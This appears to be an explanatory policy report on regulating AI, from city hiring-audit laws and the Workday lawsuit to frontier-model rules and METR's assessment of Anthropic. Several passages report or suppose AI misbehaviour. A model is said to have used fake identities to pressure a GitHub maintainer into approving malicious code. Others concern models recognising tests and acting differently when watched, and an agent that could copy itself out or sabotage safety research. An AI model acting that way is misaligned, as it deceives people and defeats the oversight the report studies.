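A lawsuit can uncover details that a published audit, which contains only totals and ratios, leaves out. During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, plaintiffs can ask for internal emails, design documents, individual applicants' records and sworn testimony. This evidence could show how a recruiter used a score, or whether engineers knew about a problem and didn't fix it. In Kistler, plaintiffs could find out what was in an applicant's profile and where a false entry came from.

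The Workday plaintiffs have found this harder than it sounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* covers a May 2026 order by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who ruled on three kinds of evidence:

- Workday could keep its bias tests secret under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice.
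- Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain the data from them on demand. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.
- Workday did have to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

Workday also had to produce historical data it had used in its bias audits, according to a summary by the news site PYMNTS. Lin upheld the privilege ruling in June.

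Published audits and lawsuits can complement each other. A state that relies only on lawsuits gives companies a reason to have their lawyers run the tests, so that bad results stay private. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for defence lawyers, advises this approach and warns that it is harder to claim privilege over routine audits under laws like New York City's. Those audits serve a regulatory purpose, and their summaries are public. An applicant's lawyer could use a summary to decide whether a case is worth bringing and which data to demand.

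California's civil rights rules offer a partial solution. A company that wants credit for testing its software has to show the court what it found, and it risks having to disclose the data behind the results. But a company with bad results can keep quiet about them. Only a duty to test and publish the results prevents that, provided the duty covers the tool.

Neither method is good at showing what a vendor's software does across the market. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. That is about 1% of all applications, a difference that could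 easily look like chance at a single small employer.

### When a state overrules its cities

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides local ordinances on the use of AI systems. Dallas and Houston therefore probably cannot pass hiring audit laws. It is less clear whether the act overrides the rules that Austin and Pflugerville passed later that year for their own surveillance tools. An opponent could argue that a rule about license plate readers with AI features is a rule about the use of AI. The cities could reply that they are only deciding how to run their own police departments. Nobody appears to have brought this dispute to court.

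A broader Texas law from 2023 blocks local rules in whole fields that state law already covers, including labour and business. Houston and two other cities persuaded a trial judge to declare it unconstitutional, but an appeals court dismissed their case in July 2025 without deciding whether the law was valid. Cities might therefore hesitate to pass an ordinance, because they may have to be sued before they learn whether they had the power to act.

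State laws that don't mention AI can also override city rules. California's civil rights statute largely reserves the regulation of employment discrimination for the state. San Francisco could argue that an audit requirement is a disclosure rule, not a ban on discrimination, but the legal risk would be considerable. This may be part of why no large California city has copied New York's law.

### Federal pressure

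The federal government has gone after AI rules and disparate impact separately, and the two efforts threaten different mechanisms.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities, from enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years. The measure would have suspended New York City's audit law, and it defined automated decision systems in nearly the same words as that law. It made an exception for general laws that treat AI like any other method, so ordinary discrimination suits could have continued. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

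President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers burdensome. It singled out Colorado's original act. An executive order can't repeal a state or city law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or a court to override one. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

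In April 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department and the EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, to stop using the disparate impact doctrine. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley at an earlier stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Mills reports that attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and that they will enforce it.

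The memorandum guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Mobley and other private plaintiffs can therefore continue without the EEOC's help. Their claims under California law would survive even if the Supreme Court narrowed the federal doctrine. But an applicant who can't find a lawyer no longer has an agency that might investigate, and that loss matters more in states without a strong law of their own.

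### One rule or many?

Employers and vendors complain about following different rules in different places. *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*, from the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, calls the state laws an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork. The complaint is fair, because if 50 cities each required a $20,000 annual audit with its own calculations, a vendor would spend $1 million a year testing one product. The patchwork also hurts applicants, whose protection depends on where the office is.

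The cost comes more from differences between the governments' rules than from the number of governments. If the 50 cities accepted the same audit, the vendor would pay for it once. Workday has found that limiting the reach of one state's law is a hard way to get uniform rules. When it argued that California's law shouldn't apply to applicants elsewhere, Lin remarked that this position would subject it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

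A better argument for acting at a higher level is that cities lack reach and staff, and New York struggled with both. Colorado can require vendors to document a tool's training data and known limitations for every employer in the state. Licence plate networks also need state rules because they cross city limits.

One argument for local rules is that they do less harm when they fail. A national law with New York's narrow definition would have exempted employers everywhere, and Congress might have taken decades to fix it. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its impact assessment requirement before any company had to complete an assessment, so nobody found out whether the assessments were useful or how much they cost.

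Uniformity can also leave everyone without a rule, as the 2025 moratorium would have done by removing state and local requirements without adding a federal one. A minimum standard that cities may exceed would answer most of employers' reasonable complaints, particularly if it set common definitions and a single audit formula. Cities have the strongest claim to go further when regulating their own purchases and police, where a stricter rule places little burden on anyone else.

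Cities are still willing to act early. In 2026 New York City's council voted overwhelmingly to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods and services, becoming the second city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. New York State already required many sellers to disclose when an algorithm had set a price using a customer's data. A retailer that wants to keep such pricing could argue in court that the city cannot ban it because the state chose to require disclosure instead.

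## Which mechanisms could work for more capable AI systems

Audits and contract terms are probably the easiest city mechanisms to adapt to more capable AI, and registers of individual uses are among the hardest. Auditors would still have to repeat their tests whenever a system changes, and would need evidence that only the developer has. Current rules for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, leave much of this to developers.

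### How these systems differ from city-regulated tools

Most of the tools that cities regulated had a single purpose, whereas a general-purpose model can be used for many. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines such models partly by the range of tasks people can adapt them to. A recruiter can use the same model to edit an email and to rank applicants, so anyone enforcing a rule about ranking applicants has to identify that use among all the others.

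These systems also change quickly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a study by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It reports that the scores of models from the developer Anthropic on a combined benchmark rose about as much in a year as they previously would have in two. A year-old audit could therefore describe a much less capable system than the one in use.

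Agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves using tools such as web browsers, also act across borders. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model used them to pressure a real person who maintained software on GitHub into approving malicious code. No city has authority over all three parties: the British tester, the American developer and the maintainer, who could have lived anywhere.

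Much of the evidence about more capable AI systems stays inside the companies that build them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites and an internal survey.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, warns that such a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the consequences aren't real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical detector to the internal activity of six models. The detector distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

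That result shows that the models carry the information, but it doesn't show that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, a problem that plate readers never posed.

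### Who the frontier rules cover

Four schemes now apply to companies that build frontier models.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Outside check | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | None required, but developers must describe how they use third parties | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially changed model |
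| New York State's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | None required | Disclosures similar to California's |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | An external auditor, to be hired by December 31, 2026 | No requirement announced |

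SB 53 uses a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, so a developer can't escape the law by changing how its customers use the model. This avoids a problem with New York City's hiring audit law, which an employer can escape by changing how it uses a tool. SB 53 could still fail to cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

The two state laws also cover a narrow set of harms. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic" risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It does not cover an unfair hiring agent, even if the agent runs on a covered model. The law also bars California's cities from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

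Neither state requires an audit, though drafts of both bills did. Instead, each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million for violating that framework. This penalty is much larger than New York City's $1,500 a day, but a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising little in its framework.

The EU code, which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work. Signatories also give the European Commission's AI Office fuller reports than they give the public. Meta declined to sign the code, though the AI Act still applies to its models.

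### The auditors due by December 31

Local Law 144 showed that an audit requirement achieves little if few companies think it applies to them and nobody checks the audits they publish. The White House accord avoids the first problem by naming its participants. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

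The announcement doesn't define independence, specify what auditors may see, or require anyone to publish their findings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The government might fill some of these gaps. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* says the accord leaves room for legislation.

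The companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, as employers and vendors do in New York City. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can be third-party auditors. Cen and Alur also point out that other industries audit the auditors. In the United States, a public board oversees the accountants who check listed companies. The EU's law on large online platforms limits how many consecutive years an auditor can work for the same platform. The accord's milestones include nothing similar.

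### What METR saw at Anthropic

An evaluator can have unusually good access and still be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusion. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and they held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else Anthropic provided, including data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

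Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and on what employees told it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

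Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, and someone worried about a race between AI companies might welcome the redactions. But the published benchmark analysis supports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, so readers can't tell how large the acceleration was without relying on METR's judgement.

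The agreement did protect METR in some respects. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could say whether the redacted evidence mattered to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this raises questions about independence. The access lets METR see more, but a company can withdraw voluntary access more easily than it can defy a legal duty to provide it.

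How much a company redacts may also depend on the subject. Earlier in 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, it had seen no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Misbehaving agents are embarrassing, but details about them are probably less useful to a competitor than a way to speed up research.

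A government body could review information that should be kept from competitors. Amsterdam's contract clauses already take this approach by letting the city publish an auditor's conclusions while keeping the source code confidential. A regulator could read the unredacted METR assessment and say publicly whether the evidence supports it. SB 53 provides part of the basis for this by requiring developers to explain redactions in the documents the law makes them publish and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

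### How much access an auditor needs

The computer scientists Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, meaning they can ask a system questions they choose and record its answers without seeing how it works inside. This protects trade secrets and lets auditors repeat the same test after the developer retrains the model. Auditors also know that the answers came from the system itself. A New York hiring audit, by contrast, normally uses records of past applicants, so the auditor doesn't choose the cases.

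One proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that a tool treats men and women alike, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. As in a trial, whoever wants to overturn the presumption has to produce the evidence. If the law presumed that a model was safe, regulators would have to prove otherwise. Presuming danger would shift that burden to the developer, which seems more sensible when only the developer has the evidence.

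Black-box tests can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. They also couldn't have answered METR's question, because a model's answers don't reveal how quickly its developer is building the next one. And if a system recognizes that it is being tested, its answers may not represent what it does with real users. Auditors can reduce this problem by making tests look realistic and comparing the results with logs of ordinary use, but getting those logs again requires the developer's cooperation.

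*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Readers could see from the level how thorough an audit was, which they can't from the word "audited" alone. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, so they could benefit if companies had to buy such audits. That is a reason for someone else to set the standard, though not to dismiss the proposal.

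In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of verification is premature. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She thinks evaluators should therefore investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. This would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

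New York City's experience partly supports her. Its law specified exactly what auditors had to calculate, so outsiders could recheck the ratios and find mistakes. But a precise formula can measure the wrong thing. A standard for frontier AI written too early might focus attention on a benchmark that developers have already learned to beat.

### Registers

An algorithm register can become outdated without anyone noticing, as Amsterdam's did when it still described a welfare model as fair after the city had abandoned it. General-purpose AI makes a register harder to keep current, because an office would need an entry for every use an employee invents. Listing the models themselves is much easier, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

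The EU is taking this approach in the AI Act, which requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list can help regulators decide which developers to question, but a job applicant in Rotterdam couldn't learn from it that one of the models was used to reject her.

The most useful addition to a register might be the date each model became available to most of its developer's employees, recorded confidentially. Brinsa points out that METR could see this date for Anthropic's models, including those the company never released. Regulators would then know which models were already helping to build their successors, which they can't learn from product launches.

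### Pre-deployment assessments

Smart Check passed Amsterdam's reviews but failed when the city used it on real applications. A good result before release is even less reassuring if the model recognises when it is being tested. "Before deployment" is also harder to define when a company's own staff have been using the model for months.

SB 53 partly addresses the second problem. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developers make these assessments themselves, and the public can't read them.

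Companies also classify themselves when they assess whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called a speedup above that factor plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

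METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk.

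These disagreements are a good sign for outside review. Anthropic let an outsider read its private reasoning and publish a different view, unlike a New York employer that exempts its own software. But Anthropic volunteered for this, and a less confident company might not.

### Approval

San Francisco's law let police keep using the surveillance tools they already had until the Board of Supervisors voted on them. An approval requirement gives officials real power only if the system stays off until they approve it.

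President Trump's executive order of June 2026 doesn't create that power. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that developers can voluntarily give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The government might still be able to use other laws, such as export controls. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the president delayed signing after industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days.

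Thirty days may be enough to test for particular hacking skills, but it is less than half the time METR spent on one question about one company. If a developer also updates a model every month and each review takes a month, officials will always be reviewing a version that is about to be replaced. It could work better to require approval only for major changes, such as a new model or permission to act without supervision. Smaller updates could go through automatically after a standard test. Somebody other than the developer should decide which changes are major.

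### Contract terms

A vendor can add AI to a product that San José has already bought without triggering the city's purchase review. Frequent updates make contracts more useful, because a contract lasts as long as the customer uses the system and can require the vendor to report every change. It can also require the vendor to hand over evidence that no customer could get by testing the product.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to seek contract terms that would require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features and to get an agency's explicit consent before training commercial models on its non-public data. A company that ignores one small city may listen to the federal government, which is a much larger customer than any city.

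The contract binds only the company that signs it. If a recruitment vendor builds its product on another company's model, the vendor can promise 30 days' notice of changes only if the model's developer promises the vendor the same. The buyer should ask to see that promise. The contract also mainly protects the customer. Job applicants can't enforce it, and an agency that likes the product may not want to enforce it.

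### Bans

Face recognition bans in San Francisco and Austin stopped police from running searches themselves, but officers asked other agencies to run some for them. A general-purpose model creates a similar loophole within a single product, because people can use it for a forbidden purpose without buying anything new.

Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends this to job applicants. An inspector can easily identify a product sold as an emotion detector, but would find it much harder to notice a recruiter uploading a recorded interview to an ordinary chatbot and asking whether the candidate seemed anxious. The EU also bans software that builds face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. That ban is probably easier to enforce, because the database itself is evidence.

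A limit on training more powerful models would have the advantage of covering few developers, whose data centres are large and expensive. But inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety, which has led to discussion of how outsiders could verify such commitments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A limit on training would have to give inspectors the right to finish their checks.

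### An agent that recruits staff

Suppose a New York company uses an AI agent to fill jobs. The agent searches online profiles, writes to promising people, screens applications and interviews candidates by chat. It runs on a frontier model, and its behaviour changes every month when the developer updates the model, but the company posts a bias audit only once a year.

New York City's law may not cover most of this. It doesn't cover people the agent never contacts, and the company can exempt the agent's screening by giving a manager's view slightly more weight than the agent's output. The frontier laws cover the underlying model but not this kind of harm. Each rule has a sensible scope, but together they leave gaps in protection for applicants.

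If the company does need an audit, the yearly figure can hide a bad month. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply every month, and the agent normally advances 100 of each. After a faulty update, the agent advances 100 men but only 50 women for one month, so that month's impact ratio is 0.5. Over the year, it advances 1,200 men and 1,150 women out of 6,000 each, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.96. The next update may fix the problem before anybody looks, but by then the agent has turned down 50 women it would normally have advanced.

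Black-box testing could catch this sooner. After each update, an auditor could send the agent 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. Suppose the agent treats 100 of the pairs differently and favours the man in 62 of them. If sex had no effect on its decisions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the threshold. If the auditor objects to any result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, this update fails. But with 12 tests a year, a perfectly fair agent would fail at least once in about 46% of years. A threshold of one in 200 reduces that to about 6%, and the 62–38 split then passes. Auditors shouldn't have to decide whether it is better to delay some fair updates or let some biased ones through. Cen and Alur's comparison with legal proof is useful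 here because a legislature can make that choice.

The test could still miss problems if the agent recognises 2,000 suspiciously similar applications, so the auditor should vary the wording of the applications and also check real results each month. Neither method would show whom the agent failed to contact, so the auditor would also need the agent's search logs.

A workable rule could combine a short automatic test after every update with a full audit each year. The company would record which version of the agent made each decision, and its contract would require notice before an update. These steps would not be very expensive once somebody has built the test. Deciding who must carry them out is harder, because the developer changes the model, the vendor sets up the agent, and the employer decides how much to rely on it. New York City put every duty on the employer, even though the employer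 knows the least about the update.

### When the danger comes before use

City rules take effect when somebody uses a tool on residents. Many of the dangers that worry frontier AI researchers arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally to build the next one. An agent could copy itself to an outside server or sabotage safety research before the company has any customers. Impact ratios don't measure this behavior, and a city council would have no proposed use to vote on. On this view, hiring audits teach us little about controlling such a model.

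The objection is largely right about what to measure, but less convincing about who should measure it and what happens next. Anthropic judged whether it had crossed its own threshold, much as employers judge whether the law covers their software. METR needed evidence that the company controlled, as New York's auditors often needed data from vendors. If one of the six companies fails to hire an auditor this month, no agency has a stated penalty to impose. Restaurant and laboratory inspectors both have the right to enter without the owner's permission and the power to close the premises.

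However, cities could recover from their failures and learn from them. Amsterdam could run a trial that harmed some applicants, see the results and stop. New York City could leave a weak definition in force for years and then correct it. A frontier developer may not get a second chance if a model escapes its control, so regulators need access and the power to stop the developer before a failure occurs.
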